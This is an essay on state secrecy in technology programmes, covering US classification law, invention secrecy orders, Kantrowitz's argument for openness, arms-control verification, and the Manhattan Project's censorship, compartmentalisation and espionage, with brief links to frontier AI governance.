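# Secrecy in State Technology Programmes and Its Effects on AI Development and International Trust

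## What states keep secret and why it matters

A state secret is information that a government withholds, usually from rival states and often from its own citizens. Governments have long hidden military plans and diplomatic letters. In the twentieth century they began to hide whole branches of science and engineering, and developed the atomic bomb, code-breaking machines, reconnaissance satellites and biological weapons in secret.

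Secrecy on that scale affects both the experts inside a programme and foreign governments. The experts cannot freely choose whom to consult or what to publish, and few outsiders can tell them when they are wrong. Foreign governments have to plan against something they cannot see. Both effects now matter for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because governments have an interest in what these models can do and some policy researchers want the state to restrict the research behind them.

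### Four things a state can hide

A government can hide that a programme exists, how its technology works, how far the work has got, or what the results are for. It can keep some of these secret even when others are public. The United States, for example, is known to have nuclear weapons, but their designs are still secret.

Hiding a programme's existence lets a state surprise its rivals. A rival that has never heard of a weapon has no reason to build its own or to prepare a defence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, the official history of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, lists surprise as one reason for secrecy. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from objecting to the programme or bargaining over it.

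Hiding how a technology works has a narrower effect, because the rival still knows there is something to find but may look in the wrong place. Around 1940, physicists in the United States voluntarily held back several papers on fission. Probably the most important one reported that carbon absorbs few neutrons, so graphite would make an excellent moderator (the material that slows neutrons in a reactor and keeps the chain reaction going). German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. They already had the basic idea, since chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938, but they lacked one correct measurement. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how American law might restrict dangerous AI, quotes this account. According to the account, the German effort might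 have gone differently if the paper had been published, but nobody can know whether that would have changed the outcome.

A state that hides its progress can protect a lead, but it can also look more dangerous than it is, because rivals must estimate its capabilities and cautious planners estimate high. Iraq destroyed most of its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 without inspectors present or records that could convince anyone afterwards. When the United States and Britain invaded in 2003, the main reason they gave was weapons that no longer existed.

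Doubts about a programme's purpose have the widest effects because they extend to civilian work. India's nuclear test of 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the Indian government called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. Doubts about India's intentions also led a group of exporting states to agree on common limits for the sale of nuclear equipment, so other buyers faced tighter rules too.

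Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguishes between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A developer could publish its safety techniques and keep its source code secret, so describing it as simply open or secret is usually too coarse. Bostrom expects the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly good for society, but finds the longer-term strategic effects much harder to predict.

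### The legal instruments

The American system is a convenient one to learn from because the government publishes the rules, even where it hides what they protect.

Classification is a government's legal marking of information so that only authorised people may see it. Executive Order 13526, reproduced on the White House's *21st Century Government* page, sets three levels according to the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: "Confidential" for damage to national security, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe that damage. The official must also set a release date, normally within ten years and at most 25, with exceptions for human intelligence sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Officials must not classify information if there is significant doubt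 about the need to do so. The order also forbids them to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or inefficiency or to prevent embarrassment, or to classify basic research with no clear relation to national security. They may classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if the facts reveal something new when put together.

A security clearance is official permission, given after a background check, to see classified information. Under the order, a person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the particular information for their work. This last condition leads to compartmentalisation, which means dividing a secret programme so that each person learns only what their task requires. A few senior officials can set up "special access programs" for information under exceptional threat, which add stricter entry rules and keep the number of people with access small.

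A separate instrument, the secrecy order, applies to private inventors. It stops a patent application and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* requires the Commissioner of Patents to issue an order when a defence agency concludes that publication would harm national security, even if the government has no property interest in the invention. An order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed annually. Inventors who publish or file abroad without consent risk losing the application and all claims against the government over the invention. Those who comply may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and seek compensation. If the inventor and the agency cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75% of the amount it considers just.

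The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported that 5,792 invention secrecy orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2018, and that 43 of that year's 85 new orders fell on private inventors who were neither government employees nor contractors. By the end of fiscal 2024 the total was 6,471, according to the Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. New orders had risen from 125 to 356 in a single year, though none of the 356 fell on a private inventor. The 2018 report adds that the government had not released its current criteria, so outsiders could count the orders but not know their real scope. Inventors seldom challenge the orders, and the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates five petitions a year to have one rescinded. Inventors may accept the orders or may think a petition is unlikely to succeed.

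The American born-secret rule reaches further still, classifying certain nuclear information from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines this information, called "Restricted Data", as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has released. Because the definition covers everything that hasn't been released, the rule applies without an official decision. Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. Congress went this far because nuclear weapons seemed so uniquely destructive that only extraordinary measures would slow their spread,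 according to an official awareness booklet, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*.

Ordinary time limits do not release Restricted Data either. A December 2025 statute, the U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025), bars the Secretary of Energy from applying the executive order's automatic declassification where doing so could release this data.

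Under the US Atomic Energy Act, a physicist who works alone from library books can, in principle, write down a secret that he has no right to share. The government has tested that principle in court once, in 1979, when it won a temporary injunction against the magazine *The Progressive* over an article about the hydrogen bomb that the author had pieced together from public sources. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, which left the constitutional question open. Mark and Scher treat the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, and they warn that courts would presume such a scheme unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

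### Documents and skills

All these instruments work best on information in the narrow sense, meaning what can be written down and copied, but being easy to copy also makes it hard to contain. The Federation of American Scientists reports that even at the Manhattan Project, which had strong security, there were more than 1,500 investigations into classified information reaching unauthorised people, most of them apparently into careless talk.

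Much technical ability is tacit knowledge, a term from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi for skills that people learn by doing and by working with others, and that documents do not fully convey. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found nobody who had managed it from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. The design was in print, so secrecy explains little of the difficulty.

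Building a technology often takes skill that documents don't record, which affects secrecy in two opposite ways. A rival who steals a blueprint may still fail to build the machine, so a programme that keeps its people can survive the loss of some of its papers. But a state that denies scientists clearance, or confines them to one compartment, loses skill that it cannot recover from their notes. Colleagues who are forbidden to discuss their work cannot teach each other much of it. Officials who think only about leaked papers will tend to miss this loss.

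### The case for secrecy and Kantrowitz's case against it

Secrecy can stop a rival from copying a design and skipping years of failed attempts, or from finding the design's weaknesses. In missile defence, for example, an attacker may send decoys along with the real warheads, and a defender who knows how the decoys work can more easily tell them apart. Secrecy also lets a state surprise its rivals, though it can use each surprise only once. These benefits come early and are easy to describe. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, accepts that a government must classify some information for national security, but weighs this against citizens' right to know what their government is doing.

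According to Edward Teller's *Secrecy in Science* (1987), the physicist Niels Bohr said that each side in the Cold War should use the weapon it handles best, which is secrecy for a dictatorship and openness for a democracy. Teller's approval of the remark is striking because he was hawkish and helped design the hydrogen bomb.

Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College who had run a large industrial research laboratory, turned the remark into an argument in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989). He defined openness as public access to the information that people need for public decisions. He granted that openness also helps adversaries, but argued that over a long peacetime rivalry, an open society gains more from its own openness than its rivals do.

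Kantrowitz based his argument on the philosopher Karl Popper's description of scientific progress as trial and the elimination of error. He argued that secrecy damages both. Secrecy hampers trial because a really new idea seldom wins support inside a hierarchy, so its inventor normally has to persuade outsiders first, which a secret project forbids. To explain the damage to the elimination of error, Kantrowitz distinguished "ordinary" errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. Open science exposes cherished errors in meetings and journals. In a closed programme, the dispute becomes a political fight that the more powerful side wins, whatever the technical merits. The harm should therefore be greatest in projects that attempt a large leap and have many mistakes to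 find, and smaller in those that make a modest improvement on a known design, which need less criticism.

He also argued that a new organisation that recruits people from open institutions in an emergency can work well in secret for a while, because its members bring their old habits with them. Over the years, people learn that secrecy also hides waste and helps careers, and those habits decay. On this view, the early successes of secret programmes are real but a poor guide to how the programmes will perform later.

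As a remedy, Kantrowitz proposed separate, open research programmes on the basic science behind classified work, so that outsiders could find the mistakes. He did not want to publish submarine positions or decoy designs.

The argument is plausible, but Kantrowitz supplied little evidence for it. He pointed out that technology developed fastest in the most open societies, but those societies were also rich, commercial and well schooled. He admitted that researchers like himself are biased towards openness because they are rewarded for publishing. Private companies also develop products in secret, and many do it very well. Market competition may expose the errors they are attached to, but the essay does not develop this point. The main question seems to be whether the harms of secrecy grow with time. If they stay roughly constant, a state can weigh them against the benefits and keep a secret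 programme going for decades. If they grow, every such programme eventually does more harm than good, and the people inside it are badly placed to notice when that happens. Both the case for secrecy and the case against it depend on what happens in real programmes, so they can be tested against the historical record.

### Why rivals need verification

Bohr's deeper worry was that states doing secret research, each afraid of the other's next breakthrough, would be driven into an arms race. He foresaw this when he learned of the Anglo-American bomb project in 1943, as The Conversation's *Open science to fight big threats like the nuclear bomb* recounts, and he urged Western leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the weapon. In his *Open Letter to the United Nations* of 1950, he published part of the memorandum he had written for President Roosevelt in July 1944. The pattern he feared, in which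 each side speeds up or takes more risk because it believes the other is close behind or ahead, is now called a race dynamic.

An agreement to slow down could help both sides, but neither has much reason to trust a bare promise, because a state that meant to cheat would make the same promise as one that meant to comply. The answer is verification, which means checking whether another state keeps an agreement without relying on its word. States can do some of this from a distance with their own instruments, such as satellites, which are called national technical means. Kantrowitz credited satellites and arms control treaties with supplying enough openness to make nuclear weapons survivable. But satellites cannot see inside a building or a computer, so a state may have to let inspectors in.

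The more an inspection reveals about a state's compliance, the more it may reveal that a rival could exploit. This is known as the transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who confirms that an object is a nuclear warhead may learn something about how to build one, and an inspector who counts missiles in their bases learns where to target them. Refusals are therefore hard to interpret, because a compliant government may turn inspectors away to protect a design or hide a weakness, and from outside it looks the same as a government hiding a violation.

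The severity of the problem depends on which of the four secrets an agreement touches. A treaty that limits the number of weapons requires each side to show that its weapons exist and how many it has, but not necessarily how they work. If inspectors can verify the existence and number of weapons without learning how they work, a state can keep that information secret. But if the same evidence reveals both, two governments may fail to agree even when they both intend to comply.

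## The Manhattan Project and its scientists

The US Army began the Manhattan Project in 1942, and American aircraft dropped its bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Secrecy around the bomb began before the project. Physicists tried to hold back papers on uranium in 1939, before any government had asked them to, and they had already closed the subject to outsiders by the time the Army took over.

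### Physicists censor themselves

The campaign for secrecy began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany. In 1933 he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron (an uncharged particle from the atomic nucleus) breaks up one nucleus and frees more neutrons, which break up others. He saw that this might be used to make a bomb. He had his patent on the idea kept secret, and in 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, his British colleagues were unenthusiastic. They thought the chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted money, because he took out patents.

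News of uranium fission, the splitting of the nucleus in two, reached New York in January 1939 and made a nuclear chain reaction far more plausible. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely result and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions. By mid-March their experiments had shown that fission releases neutrons. They sent off their papers the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. At a meeting three days later, Szilard and Edward Teller argued for secrecy. Fermi hated the idea, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing.

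Szilard and his friends then proposed a fairly practical plan to other laboratories. Physicists would keep sending papers to the journals, which would record who had been first but not print the papers. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would circulate the manuscripts among themselves. Two prominent British physicists promptly agreed, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined.

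Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to keep their results secret. They had already reported that fission releases neutrons, and early in April they cabled that they would publish their next result too. Joliot-Curie believed in an international fellowship of scientists, and the team also had practical reasons to refuse. They needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power, and they doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. Fermi had written to them in February without mentioning secrecy. They had also read an American press release that wrongly implied a Washington group had beaten them to the discovery. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

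On 22 April 1939 the journal *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted a warning to the British government and two separate letters to German ministries. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that the German war office had a secret nuclear project by the end of April.

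Blaming all this on one refusal would be unfair. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, describes the prospect of an enormously destructive bomb as common knowledge in 1939. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week of hearing about fission. Silence could perhaps have kept a measurement from other countries for some months, but it could hardly have hidden the idea.

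A second attempt in 1940 succeeded. Szilard withheld his own long paper on how to build a reactor, and persuaded a graduate student to hold back his thesis. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement of carbon, but the Columbia administrator George Pegram eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could itself undergo fission. This was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. He agreed to delay publication. In June, however, two Berkeley physicists published the discovery of neptunium, the step before plutonium, because they had not seen the connection.

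The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who used his seat on a scientific committee in Washington to write to journal editors. He proposed that authors send papers on fission to his committee, which would let harmless ones through and circulate sensitive ones to a few people. Breit expected to publish the papers later with their original dates, so that their authors would still get the credit. Within a few weeks he had imposed complete censorship on American fission research without government involvement. The war explains much of the change, since German troops were by then pursuing the remains of the French army. But Breit also had the journals' support, offered authors eventual credit for their work, and did not need anyone in Paris to agree.

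The effect on Germany is hard to judge. Withholding the carbon result may have kept German scientists committed to heavy water, but Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of carbon in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Withholding Turner's paper didn't keep the idea of plutonium from the Germans, who worked it out themselves in July 1940. The Soviet Union didn't have the idea until its spies reported it in 1943, and its physicists found the neptunium paper only then, three years after publication. A published result may therefore be of little use to a rival that doesn't already know why it matters.

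### Gathering the experts

Ord estimates that the American programme had cost $1.83 billion by the time Japan surrendered, equal to about nine days of American war spending. In June 1944 the Manhattan Project employed a little over 125,000 people, almost one in a thousand of the American population. Working conditions were bad and many left, so roughly 500,000 people worked on it in total. Nobody kept a careful count of the scientists, but the Atomic Heritage Foundation estimates that there were between 6,000 and 10,000, with perhaps a third to a half of them at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs.

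All the scientific work came to only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost. The plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated the rare form of uranium that works in a bomb, took 60%, and the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State took another 20%. The scientists' small share of the cost understates their importance, because money could buy more concrete and labourers within months, whereas a nuclear physicist took many years to train. Radar and other war work also needed the same people. Ord therefore treats scientists as a separate, tightly limited resource, and doubts that any country could have gained many more elite ones before the war ended.

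The Manhattan Project had its scientists partly because America already had a large network of well-funded universities, and partly because of Hitler. Ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would later win Nobel Prizes left Germany soon after he came to power, along with half of the German nuclear physicists cited in the literature before 1933. A programme that relied on refugees could not be very strict about foreign origins. In August 1940 US military intelligence called Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilard "very pro-German", and recommended against employing either on secret work, according to documents quoted in The New York Review of Books. Both judgements were wrong. Fermi had left Italy because its race laws affected his Jewish wife, and Szilard was terrified of the Nazis. Had officials followed the advice, the programme would have lost the two physicists who led the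 early work on reactors.

In Britain too, refugees made the decisive advance. Early in 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form, where others had imagined tons. The figure was too low, but it made the weapon look feasible. A British committee studied the idea and sent its report to Washington in 1941. Lyman Briggs, who led the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist from the British programme, had to fly over to ask why nobody had replied. The Americans had assumed for two years that a uranium bomb would use slow neutrons, which would only have produced a fizzle, until the British corrected them. By Ord's dating, a Soviet agent in London had passed on a summary of the report by September, about when American scientists saw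 it and perhaps slightly before.

### Compartments and open discussion

Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took charge in September 1942, believed in strict compartmentalisation. He thought it protected against spies and kept scientists working on the bomb when they might otherwise have followed their curiosity. At the plants the compartments were very tight, and the vast majority of employees did not know what they were helping to make (Wellerstein, 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*).

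Oppenheimer, whom Groves had chosen to direct Los Alamos, obtained a different arrangement there. The Army fenced the laboratory and restricted travel and contact with outsiders, but inside, the scientific staff could talk to one another fairly freely. Groups described their progress and difficulties at a weekly colloquium, which Groves accepted reluctantly. Even so, the associate director, Edward Condon, resigned after about six weeks, largely over the security rules.

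The freedom to talk was especially useful in the summer of 1944. The laboratory had planned a gun-type plutonium bomb, which would fire one piece of plutonium into another. Tests then showed that reactor-made plutonium contained an impurity that would start the reaction before the pieces had come together. The only remaining option was implosion, in which carefully shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Seth Neddermeyer had proposed this at the laboratory's opening discussions in April 1943, but most of his colleagues had been sceptical. Because the idea was already familiar across the laboratory, Oppenheimer could reorganise most of the staff around it within weeks. Ord thinks implosion probably would not have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Teller and George Kistiakowsky, whose expertise ranged from mathematics to explosives.

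The theorist Richard Feynman later described how secrecy affected the young, technically trained soldiers who ran the punched-card calculating machines at Los Alamos. Nobody had told them what the numbers were for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they began to work nights and invent better methods. By Feynman's count, they completed nine problems in the next three months, compared with three in the previous nine months. Some of the gain came from running several problems through the machines at the same time, which they might have thought of without knowing the purpose, so the disclosure may not explain the whole increase.

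None of this proves that compartments would have failed at Los Alamos, and the compartmentalised plants also succeeded. The uranium and plutonium bombs were ready within days of each other. Ord distinguishes between "insight", where a few talented people can make sudden progress, and "grind", where progress comes steadily with money and labour. I expect compartments to harm grind much less, since a worker can watch a dial correctly without knowing what it measures. But an industrial plant may also need insight, and its managers may not realise it.

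### Two safety problems

Oak Ridge had such a problem with uranium-235, which starts a chain reaction by itself if enough of it collects in one place. At a plant this would release a burst of radiation that could kill anyone nearby, though it would not cause a nuclear explosion. According to a lecture Feynman gave about thirty years later, the Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and were confident that the plant would never have that much in one place. But water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so a solution in a tank becomes dangerous with far less material. The people who handled the tanks did not know this. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos, saw how they stored the solutions and raised the alarm.

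Los Alamos calculated safe quantities and sent Feynman to explain them. The officer in charge still did not want the plant staff to know. On Oppenheimer's advice, Feynman replied that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff understood how the danger arose. The officer thought about it for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman then explained how neutrons behave, and the engineers redesigned parts of the plant.

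The story rests mainly on the memory of a man who enjoyed telling it, but its logic is sound. A list of rules covers only the situations its writers foresaw, and an engineer who knows why the rules exist can recognise a situation they missed. Understanding the danger did not guarantee safety either. Oak Ridge had no criticality accident during the war, but Los Alamos did, even though its physicists understood the danger. Harry Daghlian received a fatal dose there in August 1945 when he dropped a brick onto an experimental assembly.

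The physicists who asked whether a bomb might destroy the world had nobody outside to consult, whereas at Oak Ridge somebody elsewhere in the programme knew the answer and could bring it to the plant. In the summer of 1942 Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would create heat without precedent on Earth, and wondered whether it might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans that would spread around the planet. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to inform Arthur Compton, his superior at the time. Further calculations convinced Teller and the others that such a reaction could not sustain itself and had looked possible only because of Teller's very pessimistic assumptions.

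They were right, and Ord gives them credit for checking. He objects that wartime secrecy prevented external review. A question about everyone's survival therefore got less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper, and the people who checked it badly wanted the bomb to go ahead. To show that scientists of this quality could be wrong, he cites the American Castle Bravo test of 1954. Los Alamos had predicted a yield of five megatons, assuming that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. It contributed a great deal, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force.

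Outside reviewers might not have helped much in 1942. Many of the best-qualified people in America and Britain already knew about the programme or soon would, and other physicists might also have missed a mistake that Hans Bethe and Oppenheimer shared. Ord's better suggestion is open even to a secret programme, because it doesn't require telling anyone new. The Manhattan Project could have asked one team to argue as strongly as possible against going ahead, and another to work through the physics separately.

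### Who could question the purpose

The scientists were free to discuss the physics but not policy. In 1941, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the government's war research, briefed President Roosevelt on the British report. Roosevelt then reserved nuclear policy for a small committee, and Bush told the scientists to keep out of it. Ord calls this a large mistake, because the scientists had thought more about the bomb's consequences than the politicians had. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking for Japan to have a chance to surrender on clearly stated terms before any bomb fell. The petition never reached President Truman, and Groves later dismissed many of the signatories.

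The few people who could ask about the project's aims let them change without much debate. The scientists had joined to deter a German bomb. According to Wellerstein, the assumption that America would use the weapon gradually took hold, and the target shifted from Germany to Japan. Congress could not question the project, because Bush had warned that defending the budget before a committee would be ruinous to secrecy. The cost rose from his estimate of $400 million to about $2 billion. Some of that increase was probably unavoidable, since nobody had built the kind of plants the project needed, but secrecy prevented outsiders from finding out how much.

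### Leaks and spies

Besides the more than 1,500 leak cases, the Federation of American Scientists cites about 100 suspected espionage cases and 200 suspected sabotage cases from the project's official history. Security officers took corrective action over more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for classified material, usually a reprimand if the offender worked for the project. They also followed odd leads. After several Protestant ministers in the South preached in 1943 about the devastating energy in small amounts of uranium-235, investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

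This effort did not stop Soviet espionage. The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain and came to Los Alamos with the British mission in August 1944. He passed on detailed documents about the implosion bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, independently volunteered to spy for the Soviets and described the same design. The second source mattered because the Soviet leadership feared American disinformation. David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied details of the explosive lenses. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet intelligence obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material in all, and most of the spies acted from political conviction.

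The open discussion at Los Alamos probably helped the spies a little, but the looser vetting of people with scarce skills seems to have mattered more. Fuchs worked on implosion himself, so he would have known about it under any rules that let him do his job. George Koval spied from Oak Ridge, where he was a radiation officer, even though work there was compartmentalised. The Army needed Fuchs's skill and relied on the British to vet him.

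Ord reports the usual estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, but notes that nobody can know for sure. Spying may also have undermined the attempt by the United States and Britain to corner the world's good uranium ore. The poor ore left to the Soviets would have made a uranium bomb slow and expensive to build, but the spies had described how to use plutonium instead.

To build its bomb, the Soviet Union needed physicists, uranium and a working reactor as well as stolen intelligence. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that the country had a strong community of physicists who could use the intelligence and could have proceeded without it, only more slowly. The country had no secure supply of uranium in August 1945, and technical problems later closed its first plutonium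 reactor for a year. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project in some way, many of them mining and prospecting for uranium. The first successful test came in August 1949, two years after the date originally given by Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head.

Soviet secrecy also affected how the scientists used what the spies had sent. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, at first suspected that the reports were a trap because they were too good, and nobody acted on the British report when it reached Moscow in 1941. Later, Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. Some of them believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and others admired what they took to be his intuition. They learned the truth only around the end of the Soviet Union, and it was an unpleasant surprise to those who thought they had solved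 the problems themselves.

Germany and Japan learned far less, but Wellerstein gives the project's security little credit for this. Both countries had weak intelligence services in the United States and missed several prominent leaks. In his summary, secrecy kept the project hidden from Congress and the American public but not from Stalin.

### What silence told the rivals

Censorship could itself be a clue. Physicists who had published on fission every few months suddenly stopped, and a foreign reader who knew the field could guess why. In the popular version of the story, told in Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals and wrote to Stalin that the West must be building a bomb. Flerov had a personal reason to look,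 because he and a colleague had discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron to start it, and according to the bookseller Ptak, their important paper had met with silence abroad.

Accounts disagree about the date and about how much Flerov achieved. Ord dates the Soviet realisation to 1940. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, write that atomic papers disappeared from the journals at the end of 1940, and Breit's committee had closed the American journals to such papers by that summer. The silence therefore began in 1940, but if Flerov was the one who noticed it, the Soviet realisation came in 1942, and Ord's date is probably only that of the silence.

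Flerov wrote to both Kurchatov and Stalin in 1942. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, the letter to Kurchatov contained pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, and nobody knows whether Stalin saw the one addressed to him. Stalin signed the order to resume uranium research on 28 September 1942. Holloway attributes that order to other intelligence, about German work, and to the physicist Abram Ioffe, who drafted it. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* also credits secret reports for the Kremlin's interest. Flerov's reasoning was good, and he may well have strengthened the case among scientists, but the spies' reports probably counted for more with the government.

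Ord doubts the Americans could have avoided this side effect. A censor could have encouraged famous physicists to keep publishing harmless work, but those working on the bomb every day would have had little to publish.

The Americans made the opposite mistake with Germany, overestimating its programme because they had too little evidence. Germany decided against a full bomb programme in 1942, but American scientists did not know this. They feared that the Germans had been running a reactor for years and might poison Allied food with radioactive material. By mid-1943 some of them had begun theoretical work on the same kind of weapon, which they dropped when further analysis made such a German attack look unlikely. German secrecy may have prolonged a needless race, since better information might have slowed the Americans down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, left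 Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that there was no serious German bomb effort. But Ord thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their own programme had they known in 1942 what the Americans were doing, so American secrecy may have prevented a more dangerous race.

### The Smyth Report and the dispersal

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb could work, which Ord considers one of the most important secrets. Until then, a government that funded a bomb project risked spending a vast sum on nothing. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin made the Soviet project his highest priority.

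Days after the bombings, the American government published an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Ord dates the release to 12 August and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* dates it to 11 August, probably because the Army gave the report to radio stations on Saturday evening and to newspapers for Sunday. Groves approved publication partly because he knew that thousands of employees would soon go home and talk. Once the report was out, staff could discuss what was in it, and the government could prosecute them for revealing anything else. The report covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium, but left out implosion. Officials also thought that citizens of a democracy should know about such an important weapon.

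Critics replied that the general outline was valuable because a rival could learn from it which methods were worth trying. The historian Michael Gordin, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes, thinks they were more right than wrong. The leading Soviet physicists already had much of the information from spies, but they could give thousands of engineers a published American book, which they could not do with stolen papers. The Soviets also compared the book's two editions sentence by sentence. American officials had removed a remark about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down, from the second edition, and the Soviets learned from the deletion that the point was important.

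According to CERN Courier, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had warned policymakers that nobody could keep the underlying ideas secret. Many politicians still believed in a single atomic "secret" that America could keep. Wellerstein attributes this partly to how few people had been allowed to think about the post-war world. The belief shaped the arguments over Bohr's proposals and the Baruch Plan for international control.

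The project's skills were easier to lose than its ideas. Most of the leading scientists at Los Alamos returned to universities within months of the war, and Oppenheimer resigned in October 1945. The scientists had accepted isolation and censorship to beat Hitler, and many would not accept them in peacetime. Wellerstein writes that the American nuclear programme languished until the late 1940s. When the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947, it found very few usable weapons and hardly anyone trained to assemble them.

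## Atomic secrecy between allies and rivals

By 1949 the United States had stopped sharing most atomic knowledge with Britain, which had helped produce it, and had failed to keep that knowledge from the Soviet Union.

### The race with Germany

The Allies feared a German bomb for more than two years after Germany gave up a full-scale effort in 1942, and they could have tried harder to learn the truth. They went to great trouble to sabotage the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for German reactor research, but Ord notes with some surprise that they seem to have done very little spying on the German programme itself. American agents looked for evidence in Italy during the invasion, and after the Normandy landings of June 1944 they raced ahead of the troops.

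American secrecy made it harder to spy on the German bomb programme. The people most likely to recognise a German reactor or separation plant were those who knew most about the American ones, and the Army did not want to risk their capture. It chose Samuel Goudsmit as scientific leader of the search, a physicist who had not worked on the bomb and could reveal little if the Germans captured him. In November 1944 his team found papers in Strasbourg which showed that German work was still at an early stage.

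The essay *Are you really in a race?* argues that the Allies sped up a dangerous technology because they mistakenly believed they were racing Germany to build it. This criticism relies partly on hindsight, because nobody in London or Washington could have known in 1941 what Berlin would decide. It is stronger for the years after 1942, when better spying might have shown that Germany was not racing, without giving Germany any information. But when the news did arrive, Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos and nearly everyone else carried on, so learning it earlier might have changed less than the essay implies.

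### Britain inside and outside the secret

Britain led atomic research in 1941, but as the American programme grew, its managers told British scientists less and less. In February 1943 Churchill complained to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, about the lack of reciprocity and asked for cooperation to resume, according to the State Department's *List of papers*.

In the agreement they signed at Quebec on 19 August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill committed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell a third party about it without the other's consent (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). Scientists working on the same research problem could exchange results freely, but the two governments would arrange exchanges about the large plants case by case. Churchill also let the President decide Britain's fair share of any commercial benefits.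 He hoped for an Anglo-American monopoly that would secure the peace after the war, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two men agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both chose to end it.

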